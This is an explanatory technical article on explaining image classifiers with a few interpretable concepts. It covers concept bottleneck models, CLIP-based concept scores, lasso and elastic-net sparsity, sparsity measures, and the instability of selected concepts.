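# Sparse linear concept discovery: explaining a classifier's decisions with a few interpretable concepts

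## Explaining a classifier with a weighted sum of a few concepts

Sparse linear concept methods express a classifier's decision as a weighted sum of a few properties that people can name. A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. For a photograph of a bird, the explanation might list "red bill" and "black wings" and show how much each adds to the score of the chosen species. Most of the work is on neural networks that classify images, with less on text.

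The practical motive is to find errors that accuracy figures hide. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) points to skin-lesion detectors that relied on visual artefacts and comment filters that treated mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity. Experts found most such faults through long studies of particular models. A short list of the concepts behind a model's decisions would let more people find such faults, provided the list accurately reflects how the model decides.

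### What a classifier computes

A modern neural-network classifier has two parts, a backbone and a decision layer. The backbone contains nearly all the layers and turns an input into a feature vector $h$, a list of numbers that often has thousands of entries. The decision layer is a single linear step. For each class $k$, it computes a score called the logit, $z_k = \sum_i w_{ki} h_i + b_k$, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant $b_k$, the bias. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

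Even a very deep network ends in a decision layer that computes weighted sums of features, but its weights are hard to read as an explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, give three reasons why an ordinary linear model is readable: its inputs are quantities with a clear meaning, such as measurements; each weight gives a positive or negative effect; and the effects add up without interacting. A decision layer has the last two properties but lacks the first, because nobody knows what each feature stands for. It also has far too many features. ResNet-50, a standard image network, produces 2,048, so with 1,000 classes its decision layer has about two million weights.

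A classifier's largest weights may explain little of what it does. Wong and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that classified 74.0% of test images correctly and restricted its decision layer to the ten features with the largest weights. Accuracy fell to 58.5%, and it was 55.2% when they kept every feature except those ten. In a language model that sorts sentences into positive and negative, the top five features alone scored 53.1%, which is close to chance, while the remaining features scored 91.3%, almost the same as the whole model.

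### Concepts, scores, weights and contributions

Concept methods replace unnamed features with named quantities. A concept is a property of inputs that a person can recognise and name. The survey *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) uses a similar definition and gives "ear", "fluffy" and "fluffy ear" as examples. It also quotes a narrower definition, under which a property counts as a concept only if it matters to the model's decision. The wider definition is more convenient because the weights are used to determine whether a property matters.

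*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) formally defines a concept as a function that assigns every input a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). Working systems usually compute a concept score instead, which measures how strongly the concept is present but can fall below 0 or exceed 1. The most common method gives each concept a direction in feature space and takes the dot product of the feature vector with that direction, up to a scaling factor.

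The decision layer then works on concept scores in place of features. A concept's contribution to a class is its score multiplied by its weight for that class, and the logit is the sum of the contributions plus the bias. Take one bird species, one photograph and three concepts, with the bias set to zero:

| Concept | Score in this photograph | Weight for the species | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
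| Red bill | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.40 |
| Black wings | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Webbed feet | 0.1 | −1.5 | −0.15 |
| **Logit** | | | **3.05** |

A concept's weight is fixed for each species, but its contribution also depends on the photograph, so ranking concepts by weight can give a different order from ranking them by contribution. "Webbed feet" has a larger absolute weight than "black wings" but contributes little here because its score is close to zero. If its score were 1.0, it would contribute −1.5 and the logit would be 1.7 instead of 3.05. The classifier chooses this species only if every other species has a lower logit, so explaining why it chose this species over a lookalike requires the contributions to both logits.

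An example with three concepts is simplified. A real concept bank, the full list of candidates, may hold hundreds or thousands of entries. The fitting procedure penalises nonzero weights, so each class uses only a few concepts.

### Concept bottleneck models and their forerunners

Classifying images by nameable properties predates the dominance of deep learning. In 2009, one group used such properties to recognise faces and another used them to identify animals. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, trace both today's models and their problems back to the animal work, which predicted attributes from an image and then the class from the attributes. This let a system recognise a category through properties it had learned on other categories. As later methods aimed for better classification, the attribute predictions often got worse, and classifiers predicted some attributes from the surrounding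 context without detecting the attributes themselves. Meanwhile, end-to-end networks, which go from pixels to label without predicting named attributes in between, became more accurate than this approach.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola brought it back in 2018 in a different form. Their self-explaining network computes $f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$, where $h_i(x)$ is the score of concept $i$ and $\theta_i(x)$ is its weight. Unlike the weights in the bird example, these change from input to input. Without further restriction, the model would be as opaque as any other deep network, so a penalty during training keeps the weights nearly constant among similar inputs, which makes the model behave locally like a linear one. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell slightly, from 99.1% without the penalty to 98.7% at its strongest setting.

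The network also learns its own concepts, and a person has to work out what each one means from the training examples that score highest on it. On digits, one concept seemed to represent diagonal strokes. These concepts may not match the ones a specialist would use.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers that first predict a set of human-chosen concepts from the input and then predict the class from those concept scores alone. Training a concept bottleneck model (CBM) therefore requires images labelled with both concepts and classes. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. The independent scheme trains the two stages separately, using true concept labels as input to the second. The sequential scheme trains the second stage on the first stage's predictions. The joint scheme trains both stages at once, with a setting that trades concept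 accuracy against class accuracy.

They tested the schemes on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis from knee x-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing. The joint and sequential models had a slightly lower error than a standard network (0.418 against 0.441, on a four-grade scale). The second was identifying 200 bird species, with 112 concepts. The standard network got 17.5% wrong, the joint model 19.9%, and the other two about 24%. Only the bird model is a weighted sum in the sense of the table above, since the x-ray model passes its concepts through a small nonlinear network.

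The main attraction of concept bottleneck models was that a person could correct the concept scores before the model made its final prediction. When Koh and colleagues supplied the true values of just two x-ray concepts, the grading error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Such corrections make sense only if the concept scores mean what their names suggest, and *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) soon cast doubt on that. It used other explanation tools to look at which parts of the input drove the learned concepts, and found that none of them corresponded to the concepts' meanings.

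### Scoring an image against a phrase

Concept labels are expensive, but a new kind of model made it possible to do without them. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors in the same space. Radford and colleagues trained them on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs to raise the cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length one) between matching images and texts and lower it between all mismatched ones.

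CLIP needs only the names of the classes to classify a photograph. It encodes a sentence such as "A photo of a robin." for each class, compares each sentence vector with the image vector, and picks the most similar. Radford and colleagues observe that this is a linear classifier whose weights are produced by the text encoder. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet in 2021, matching the original ResNet-50, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

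The same operation yields concept scores. Encoding "red bill" with the text encoder, instead of a class name, gives a concept direction, and the dot product of that direction with the image vector is the concept's score. Building a concept bank therefore requires only a list of phrases.

It is less clear what the score measures. CLIP learned which text goes with which image, so a photograph may match "red bill" because it shows a species that people often describe that way, even when the bill is out of view. Single words can also be ambiguous, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. CLIP is also weak on specialist terms. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) gives the example of "blue whitish veil", a sign that dermatologists look for in melanoma.

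### Explaining a classifier and replacing its last layer

Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed the other obstacle to concept bottlenecks, the need to train a whole network from scratch. Their post-hoc CBM keeps the backbone of a trained model frozen, computes concept scores from its features, and fits a new sparse decision layer on top. Sources differ on whether the result explains the original model. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the method as designed to explain classifiers built on deep networks, while Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, write that concept bottlenecks are "meant to replace the original black-box model".

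Kumar and Ahuja have the stronger argument, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit the new layer to the true class labels without using the old decision layer. To explain the old model, one would fit the new layer to that model's outputs, which is how *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) defines a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complex one. The difference is clearest when the original classifier makes a mistake, such as labeling a tern as a gull. A good explanation must also arrive at "gull", and for the same reasons, while a good replacement should answer "tern".

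Similar accuracy does not show that two models make the same decisions either. On the bird photographs, the original model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues scored 61.2% and its concept version 58.8%. Models with those scores could agree on as few as one photograph in five. The real agreement must be far higher, since both models use the same backbone, but it has to be measured.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the original model reached 70.1% accuracy and the concept version 52.0%. A hybrid version reached 68.0% by adding a second linear layer that reads the raw features directly, so the 16-point gain comes from a part of the model that no concept describes.

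A hospital choosing a system can use the readable replacement, because the explanation is then the model itself. An auditor examining decisions that a system has already made needs an explanation of that system. The auditor's job is harder in one respect, since a network trained without concept labels may not represent the concepts cleanly. When Koh and colleagues used linear probes to predict the 112 bird concepts from their standard network, the probes got about 9% of concept labels wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models.

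### Three demands

Such an explanation should meet three requirements. It should use few concepts. It should have fidelity, meaning that the concept-based model reproduces the black-box model's outputs. It should also have concept correctness, meaning that each score tracks the property its name describes. Any two of these are easy to meet without the third. The original decision layer has perfect fidelity and no mislabeled features, but it uses thousands of features. A field-guide entry for the species is short and correct but unrelated to the classifier.

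Kumar and Ahuja show that, apart from the bias, a class's logit equals the projection of the feature vector onto the direction of the class's weight vector, multiplied by that vector's length. Treating this direction as a concept gives an explanation with one concept per class and no error, but the only accurate description of the concept is "whatever raises the score of this class".

Papers often use "faithfulness" for two of these demands. Kumar and Ahuja use it to mean fidelity, while *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean concept correctness. The latter paper shows that a model can classify well even when its concepts are random directions, partly because concept scores can carry class information unrelated to the concepts' names (leakage). Panousis and Marcos ask for sparsity, correct concepts and classification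 accuracy, which are the right demands for a model that replaces the classifier, but an explanation of the classifier needs fidelity instead of accuracy.

Four datasets, or families of datasets, recur in the experiments:

- CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes, according to Krizhevsky, one of its creators; CIFAR-100 is its sister set with 100 classes.
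- ImageNet, in its usual version, has 1,000 classes of everyday objects and animals and about 1.28 million training images.
- Places365 has photographs of scenes, such as kitchens and forest paths, in 365 categories.

Only CUB, of these, comes with attribute labels as standard, which is why so many tests of concept correctness use birds. The labels are noisy because crowdworkers without expert knowledge supplied them, and one might call a belly red where another called it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species and kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species shared. As a result, every bird of a species has the same labels, including females and young birds that look quite different from the adult male. Caltech also warns that some CUB photographs appear in ImageNet, so a backbone trained on ImageNet may have been trained on part of the test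 set.

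## Choosing a few concepts for each class

A sparse decision layer is a linear layer in which nearly all the weights are exactly zero. The usual method fits all the weights at once and adds a penalty that drives most of them to zero, because trying every combination of concepts is impractical. A bank of 500 concepts has about 255 billion subsets of five.

### How a penalty produces zeros

Take one class, and let $X$ be a table with a row for each of $N$ training inputs and a column for each concept. Let $y$ be the target values and $\beta$ the weights. The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, chooses the weights that minimise

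$$\frac{1}{2N}\lVert y - X\beta\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second is the sum of the absolute weights, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$ that the user sets. Each column must first be rescaled to mean zero and variance one, because a concept with small scores would otherwise need a large weight and receive a larger penalty.

When the columns are uncorrelated, the lasso has a simple solution for each weight. If $a$ is the weight that the concept would get without a penalty, the lasso weight follows the soft-threshold rule:

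$$S_\lambda(a) = \begin{cases} a-\lambda & \text{if } a > \lambda \\ a+\lambda & \text{if } a < -\lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

At a threshold of 0.5, coefficients of 2.0, 0.9 and 0.3 become 1.5, 0.4 and 0. The third concept drops out because moving its weight slightly away from zero would increase the penalty more than it reduces the error. Ridge regression, which penalizes squared weights, keeps all three concepts because the square of a tiny weight is negligible. At the same strength, it gives 1.33, 0.6 and 0.2.

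The rule also shrinks the weights it keeps. Here the largest loses a quarter of its size, so a sparse layer understates the effect of the concepts it keeps unless someone refits their weights without the penalty.

Wong and colleagues used the elastic net, which mixes the two penalties:

$$\lambda\left[\alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1 + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2\right].$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the lasso, and setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ridge regression. For uncorrelated columns, the elastic net applies the soft threshold at $\lambda\alpha$ and then divides the result by $1 + \lambda(1-\alpha)$. Concept models commonly use $\alpha = 0.99$, which is nearly the lasso.

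For a classifier, cross-entropy (the usual classification loss) replaces the squared error, and the penalty covers the weights of all classes together. One value of $\lambda$ therefore sets the average number of concepts per class, but some classes get more than others. The target is the true label, or the black-box model's output when the aim is to explain that model.

Nobody knows the right $\lambda$ in advance, so solvers compute a whole series of layers, from the strongest penalty to a weak one. This series is the regularisation path. For the three coefficients above, part of it looks like this:

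| $\lambda$ | Weight A | Weight B | Weight C | Concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3 |

The path starts at the smallest $\lambda$ that removes every concept. Wong and colleagues computed 100 layers, with $\lambda$ spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from that value down to a thousandth of it, and started each fit from the previous solution to save time. The order in which features enter the path roughly ranks them by usefulness. The user then picks one layer by weighing sparsity against accuracy on held-out data.

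### Fitting the layer on a million images

Statisticians had used such paths for years, but their software could not handle a decision layer of modern size. The standard package, glmnet, updates one weight at a time, which is hard to parallelize on a GPU. Ordinary gradient descent handles the absolute value's kink at zero badly and needs a long schedule of shrinking steps to converge.

Wong and colleagues built a solver, GLM-SAGA, that repeats two operations on small batches of examples. It first takes a gradient step with a corrected gradient. The correction subtracts the gradient stored when the solver last used the same examples and adds the average of the stored gradients over the whole dataset. This reduces noise, so the weights settle even if the step size stays constant. The solver then applies the elastic-net threshold to every weight, which sets some weights to exactly zero.

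Storing old gradients would normally take too much memory. For ImageNet, with 1.28 million images, 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, the solver would have to store about 2.6 trillion numbers. In a linear model, however, each gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the feature vector, so the solver needs to store only the errors, about 1.3 billion numbers, which fit on a single graphics card. With this shortcut, the published convergence proof no longer strictly applies, although the method converged well in practice.

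GLM-SAGA computed a full path on features from 50,000 CIFAR-10 images in 33 minutes, while glmnet took 776 minutes. The comparison somewhat favours GLM-SAGA, which ran on a graphics card while glmnet ran on a six-core processor. With only 1,000 images, glmnet was faster, taking 2 minutes to GLM-SAGA's 9. GLM-SAGA computed the full ImageNet path in about six hours. Many later concept models use the same solver on concept scores instead of raw features.

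### About 20 features in place of 2,048

In the founding experiment, from 2021, Wong and colleagues used a trained network's features without naming them. They froze the backbone, fitted a series of decision layers of varying sparsity, and chose the sparsest one whose accuracy on held-out data was no more than 5% below the best. On ImageNet, the chosen layer used about 20 features per class instead of all 2,048, and classified 72.24% of test images correctly, against 74.03% for the dense layer.

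They then repeated the earlier test on both kinds of layer, keeping only the features with the largest weights for each class. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. "Top" means the ten features with the largest weights per class for images and the five for text, and "rest" means all the others.

| Task | Dense: all | Dense: top | Dense: rest | Sparse: all | Sparse: top | Sparse: rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
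| ImageNet | 74.03 | 58.46 | 55.22 | 72.24 | 69.78 | 10.84 |
| Ten Places365 scenes | 83.30 | 83.60 | 81.20 | 77.40 | 77.40 | 10.00 |
| Sentence sentiment | 91.51 | 53.10 | 91.28 | 90.37 | 90.37 | 50.92 |
| Severely toxic comments | 71.53 | 50.00 | 50.14 | 67.57 | 50.00 | 50.00 |

On ImageNet, the sparse layer's ten largest features account for most of its accuracy, and removing them leaves little. The dense layer's accuracy is not concentrated like this. On the scene task, the dense layer's top ten features match the accuracy of the whole layer, but the remaining features do nearly as well without them. Many features here duplicate one another, so a list of ten is one of several that would work.

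Sparsity lowered accuracy by 5.9 points on the scenes, far more than on ImageNet. It also does not guarantee a short explanation. For severely toxic comments, using only the sparse layer's top five features gives 50% accuracy, which is chance on this balanced test. An ImageNet network trained to resist adversarial changes to its images dropped from 59.99% to 45.82% when its sparse layer kept only ten features per class. Sparsity helped in some other cases, raising accuracy on comments containing insults from 72.72% to 77.14%. People shown the features also predicted a sparse layer's behaviour better than a dense layer's.

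All these figures measure accuracy against the true labels, not agreement with the original layer.

### Why the top of a dense list is not an explanation

A common shortcut is to keep the dense layer and show the user its five largest concepts. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, tested this on the CUB birds with four concept bottleneck models whose concepts were phrases generated by a language model. For each class, they kept the five concepts with the largest absolute weights, deleted the rest, and counted the predictions that changed.

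| Model | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| VLG-CBM, trained to use about five concepts per class | 0.12% |
| LF-CBM | 49.21% |
| LaBo | 81.40% |
| LM4CV | 98.34% |

The figure for VLG-CBM was almost bound to be low, because its classes already used five concepts on average and pruning affected only those that had more. The other three rows are more informative. For LM4CV, a reader shown the top five concepts would know almost nothing about how the model reached its answers. LF-CBM has a sparse layer with no limit of five concepts, and half its predictions still changed.

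Many small contributions can outweigh a few large ones. In one photograph that Srivastava and colleagues examined, LaBo's five largest contributions were 0.02 each, while the remaining concepts together contributed 41.25. Small contributions can also reverse the ranking that the five largest suggest. Suppose species A gets five contributions of 1.0 and 200 of −0.02, and species B gets five of 0.6 and 200 of 0.01. A leads by 5 to 3 on the five largest contributions, but the logits are 1 for A and 5 for B, so the model predicts B.

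Pruning a dense layer also leaves the remaining weights with values that no longer suit the task, because they were fitted together with the weights that were deleted. A sparse fit adjusts the remaining weights to work without the others. The test is limited because it ranked concepts only by weight. Pruning by contribution, recomputed for each photograph, would probably change fewer predictions, but it could not help in a case like LaBo's, where no five concepts make up a noticeable part of the logit.

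### Counting the concepts

Comparing two concept models fairly requires a common measure of sparsity. Srivastava and colleagues proposed the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class. With $C$ classes and $w_{ki}$ as the weight of concept $i$ for class $k$,

$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[w_{ki}\neq 0],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The bird example in the previous section has weights of 2.0, 1.0 and −1.5. Treated as a model with one class, it has an NEC of 3.

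They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, because a person can easily check five concepts and because a low NEC limits leakage. They compute 50 layers along the regularisation path, take the one whose NEC is closest to 5, and delete its smallest weights until its NEC is exactly 5.

Limiting NEC is restrictive when a task has few classes. A limit of five per class allows up to 5,000 different concepts on ImageNet, but at most 15 with three classes, and only five for a yes-or-no task with a single output. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, point out that a class may need more concepts than any one of its images does. ImageNet's pineapple class, for example, includes images of peeled fruit and of plants in a field. They had 73 concepts for seven classes of skin lesion, and an NEC of 5 would allow the classifier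 to use at most 35 of them.

Their alternative is the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which counts contributions instead of weights. Let $u_{ki}(x)$ be the absolute contribution of concept $i$ to class $k$ for input $x$, and let $u_{k(1)}(x) \ge u_{k(2)}(x) \ge \dots$ be the same values in descending order. For a coverage level $\tau$, usually 0.95, and $N$ inputs,

$$\mathrm{NCC}_\tau = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{x}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\min\Big\{m : \sum_{j=1}^{m}u_{k(j)}(x) \ge \tau\sum_i u_{ki}(x)\Big\}.$$

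In the bird example, the absolute contributions are 2.40, 0.80 and 0.15, which add up to 3.35. Red bill covers 72% of the total, and red bill with black wings covers 95.5%, so the NCC at 95% is 2. If the bird did have webbed feet, with a score of 1.0, the third contribution would be 1.50 and the total 4.70. The two largest would cover only 83%, so the NCC would be 3. The NEC is 3 in both cases because the weights have not changed.

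NCC suits explanations of single decisions, but it doesn't limit the total number of concepts per class, so someone who wants to understand a whole class may still face dozens. The uncovered 5% can also matter when two classes have similar logits. If the absolute contributions to a logit add up to 20, the omitted concepts can contribute as much as 1.0, which may exceed the gap between the winner and the runner-up. Both measures describe a fixed decision layer, whereas some methods choose a new set of concepts for each input.

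A short list can also be awkward to read because some entries describe absent concepts, such as "NOT a red crest on the head". The solver standardises the scores, so a concept that is weaker than average in a photograph gets a negative score, which supports the class if the concept's weight is also negative. On the CUB test photographs, Srivastava and colleagues found that such entries made up 23.10% of the top-five entries for LF-CBM and 0.56% for VLG-CBM. NEC and NCC count them like any other concept, although "not red" is much less informative than "yellow".

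How much accuracy a model loses by using only a few concepts depends heavily on which concepts it uses. De Santis and colleagues compared models' accuracy at an NCC of 5 and their average accuracy over six levels from 5 to 30. On CUB, LF-CBM scored 58.08% at 5 and 71.09% on average, a gap of 13 points. Their own model, which takes its concepts from the classifier's features, scored 73.70% and 74.18%, against 76.67% for the black-box model. On ImageNet it reached 72.18% at an NCC of 5, four points below the black-box model's 76.15%. They left out the original VLG-CBM because leakage made it effectively a black box, so we can't tell from its 0.12% in the pruning test whether its five concepts mean what their names suggest.

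### Near-duplicate concepts and unstable lists

A concept bank often contains near-duplicates, such as "red bill" and "reddish beak". If their two columns are identical, only the sum of their weights affects the prediction. Suppose the class needs a total weight of 2. Weights of 2 and 0 give a lasso penalty of 2, and so do weights of 1 and 1, so the lasso can return either. The squared penalty is lower for equal weights, since $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ and $2^2 + 0^2 = 4$. The elastic net includes both penalties, so it gives identical concepts equal weights.

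The sharing is much weaker when the concepts are only nearly identical. Take two standardised concepts with a correlation of 0.99 and a target that equals exactly twice the first, with $\lambda = 0.1$. Solving the elastic-net equations gives these weights:

| Penalty | First concept | Second concept |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso ($\alpha = 1$) | 1.90 | 0 |
| Elastic net, $\alpha = 0.99$ | 1.86 | 0.04 |
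| Elastic net, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1.12 | 0.78 |

At the usual setting of 0.99, the elastic net behaves almost like the lasso, and deleting small weights to reach a target NEC would remove the second concept. Sharing weight substantially between the two concepts requires a much larger squared penalty, which makes the list of concepts longer.

Whether the lasso's selection is unique depends on the data. In *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, Ryan Tibshirani (2012) proves that there is either one lasso solution or infinitely many, all giving the same predictions. Two solutions never give a variable weights of opposite sign, but they can select different variables. In his example, with five observations and ten variables, one algorithm selected the first four variables and another only the first three. He also shows that the solution is unique with probability one when the columns come from a continuous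 distribution. Concept scores computed by a network usually meet this condition, but yes-or-no labels do not. For example, two CUB attributes that belong to exactly the same species would have identical columns after the majority vote within each species.

Even a unique answer can change with the training sample. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove that when two variables are equally good stand-ins for the same hidden quantity, the lasso tends to select one of them, with an equal chance of either. A second training set from the same source could therefore produce an explanation with a different concept, at the same accuracy.

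An auditor therefore cannot conclude from a weight of zero that a classifier ignores a property. Suppose "webbed feet" and "water in the background" almost always occur together in the training photographs. A sparse layer may keep "webbed feet" and drop the water, although the original network responds mainly to the water. The resulting list of concepts would look reassuring and fit the network's outputs on those photographs about as well as the correct list.

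One check is to refit the layer on many random halves of the data and count how often each concept appears, a method known as stability selection. Faletto and Bien show that near-duplicates undermine this too, because different fits select different duplicates. If two variables stand in for the same important quantity, each appears in about half of the fits, while a less important variable with no duplicate appears in nearly all of them. In a simulation with ten stand-ins, many weaker variables ranked above all ten. They propose counting how often at least one member of a group of similar variables appears. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) attributes the problem to counting each variable as either selected or not, and proposes comparing the spaces that the selected variables span.

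Recent work has also tried to make the selection more stable. In *A Stable Lasso*, Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025) rank the variables using a method that allows for correlation, then penalise high-ranked variables less. They simulated 100 datasets, each with 100 observations and 1,000 variables in five groups, with correlations between 0.8 and 0.99 and only one variable that mattered in each group. They measured stability on a scale where 1 means the same selection on every random half of the data. Their method reached a median of 0.75, and the plain lasso had the lowest median of the methods in the main comparison. The adaptive lasso selected many wrong variables even though it was the most stable. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) removes the correlation between the columns before selecting. That suits prediction better than explanation, because a "red bill" column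 no longer measures red bills once everything it shares with other concepts is removed.

These statistical studies did not use concept scores from image classifiers, so it is uncertain how large the problem is there. The closest evidence comes from Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trained ten concept bottleneck models from different random starting points, kept those with nearly equal accuracy, and listed each model's ten most important concepts. Together the lists held 51 different concepts on CUB and 43 on AwA2, a set of animal photographs, where full agreement would have given ten. The models had ordinary dense class layers and learned their own concept scores, so this is a broader kind of disagreement than the lasso's choice between duplicates. It does show that models with nearly equal accuracy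 can give very different explanations.

Feng and colleagues trained models to differ, and five of the models recognised beavers for quite different reasons. One relied mostly on the absence of traits such as stripes and flying, while another relied mostly on chewing teeth and small size.

Designers can reduce the ambiguity before fitting. De Santis and colleagues merge concepts whose names have text embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.98. This catches synonyms but not differently named properties that occur together, such as the feet and the water. Some methods that build on GLM-SAGA also change the features themselves. *Take 5* (2023) selects a diverse set of features, fits a sparse layer to them, and then fine-tunes the features to suit that layer. The later Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model, as *DINO-QPM* (2026) describes it, assigns each class a fixed small number of features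 with a weight of 1 and gives all others 0. Its selection step penalises similarity between the chosen features, which discourages near-duplicates. Both methods retrain the features after selecting them, so they replace the original classifier rather than explain it.

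## Concepts taken from an external bank

A sparse layer can choose only among the concepts in its bank, so the bank limits the explanation. Researchers have built external banks from example photographs, phrases that a vision-language model can score, lists written by a language model, and labels from an object detector. The later sources need far less human labelling, but fewer people check what the concepts mean.

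### Concept directions from example images

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which lets a user define a concept with examples after the classifier has been trained. The user collects photographs that show the concept, such as striped things, and photographs that do not. The network turns both sets into feature vectors at a chosen layer, and a linear classifier learns to separate them. The concept activation vector $v_C$ is perpendicular to the separating boundary and points to the side where the concept is present.

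TCAV then measures how a small step in that direction would change a class's logit. For an input with feature vector $h$, the sensitivity of class $k$ is

$$S_{C,k}(h) = \nabla_h z_k(h)\cdot v_C ,$$

the gradient of the logit multiplied by the concept vector. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs whose sensitivity is positive. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a variant that averages the sensitivities instead. It also explains why the method needs a significance test: any two piles of photographs yield some direction, so the user has to compare the concept's score with the scores of random images.

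TCAV can test whether the concept "woman" mattered when a network recognised a doctor, an example from the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). It handles one concept at a time, so its scores do not add up to a logit. It is also uninformative at the last layer, where the gradient is the class's weight vector and is therefore the same for every photograph. The TCAV score there can only be 0 or 1. For example, with class weights of (2, −1) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is always 0.4, so the score is 1.

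The post-hoc CBM of Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2022) puts many such vectors to work together. For each concept they took 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and trained a linear separator on the features. With $c_i$ as the resulting vector, the concept score is

$$s_i(x) = \frac{h\cdot c_i}{\lVert c_i\rVert_2^2}.$$

A feature vector of (3, 1) and a concept vector of (2, 0) give a score of 6/4 = 1.5. The formula treats each concept separately, so if the vectors for "red bill" and "red crest" point in similar directions, a red bill raises both scores. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) lists a simpler way to get a direction, subtracting the average features of the negative examples from those of the positive ones.

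The example images need not come from the classifier's own training data. For the CIFAR sets, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 170 concepts from Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, settings and textures. On CIFAR-10 the concept model reached 77.7% accuracy, against 88.8% for the original. For telling malignant from benign skin lesions they had only eight concepts, all terms that dermatologists use. The concept model's chance of ranking a random malignant lesion above a random benign one was 0.947, against 0.963 for the original. On a second skin dataset the figures were 0.736 and 0.821. This is a clear loss, though the paper describes both skin results as matching the original.

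Learning concepts from external images greatly reduces labelling. On CUB, an ordinary concept bottleneck needed about 20 times as many annotations to reach similar accuracy. However, a concept direction learned on one kind of photograph may not work on another, a failure that Schmalwasser and colleagues analyse.

### Phrases in place of photographs

With CLIP as the backbone, text vectors can replace the example photographs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. For each class name, they looked up what the thing is, what it has, what it is part of, what it is made of and what its properties are. The results for "cat" include whiskers, four legs and sharp claws. The lookups gave 206 concepts for CIFAR-10 and 527 for CIFAR-100.

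The concept model's accuracy rose to 83.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.0% to 60.0% on CIFAR-100. Part of the gain may come from having more concepts, since 527 directions keep more of the feature vector than 170 do. The method works only with CLIP's own image encoder, and ConceptNet contains little about specialist classes.

### Lists written by a language model

Label-Free CBM (LF-CBM) removed both restrictions. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-3 three things about every class: the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. They included two worked examples in each prompt and ran each prompt twice. For "goldfish", GPT-3 returned phrases such as "bright orange color" and "a long, flowing tail". For CUB, they used only the first question.

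The raw list is noisy, so five filters follow. The table traces them on a freshly generated list for CIFAR-10.

| Filter | A concept goes if | Examples removed | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Raw list) | | | 177 |
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Class names | its text similarity to a class name exceeds 0.85 | "a car", "vehicle", "truck driver" | 164 |
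| Duplicates | its similarity to a concept already kept exceeds 0.9 | "4 wheels" (duplicate of "four wheels") | 154 |
| Presence | its five highest CLIP scores on the training images average below 0.25 | "legs", "passengers" | 147 |
| Learnability | the backbone's features cannot reproduce its CLIP scores | "a wheel", "a bed" | 142 |

Oikarinen and colleagues set the cutoffs by trial and error. Only the presence cutoff varies between datasets, up to 0.28 for Places365 and ImageNet.

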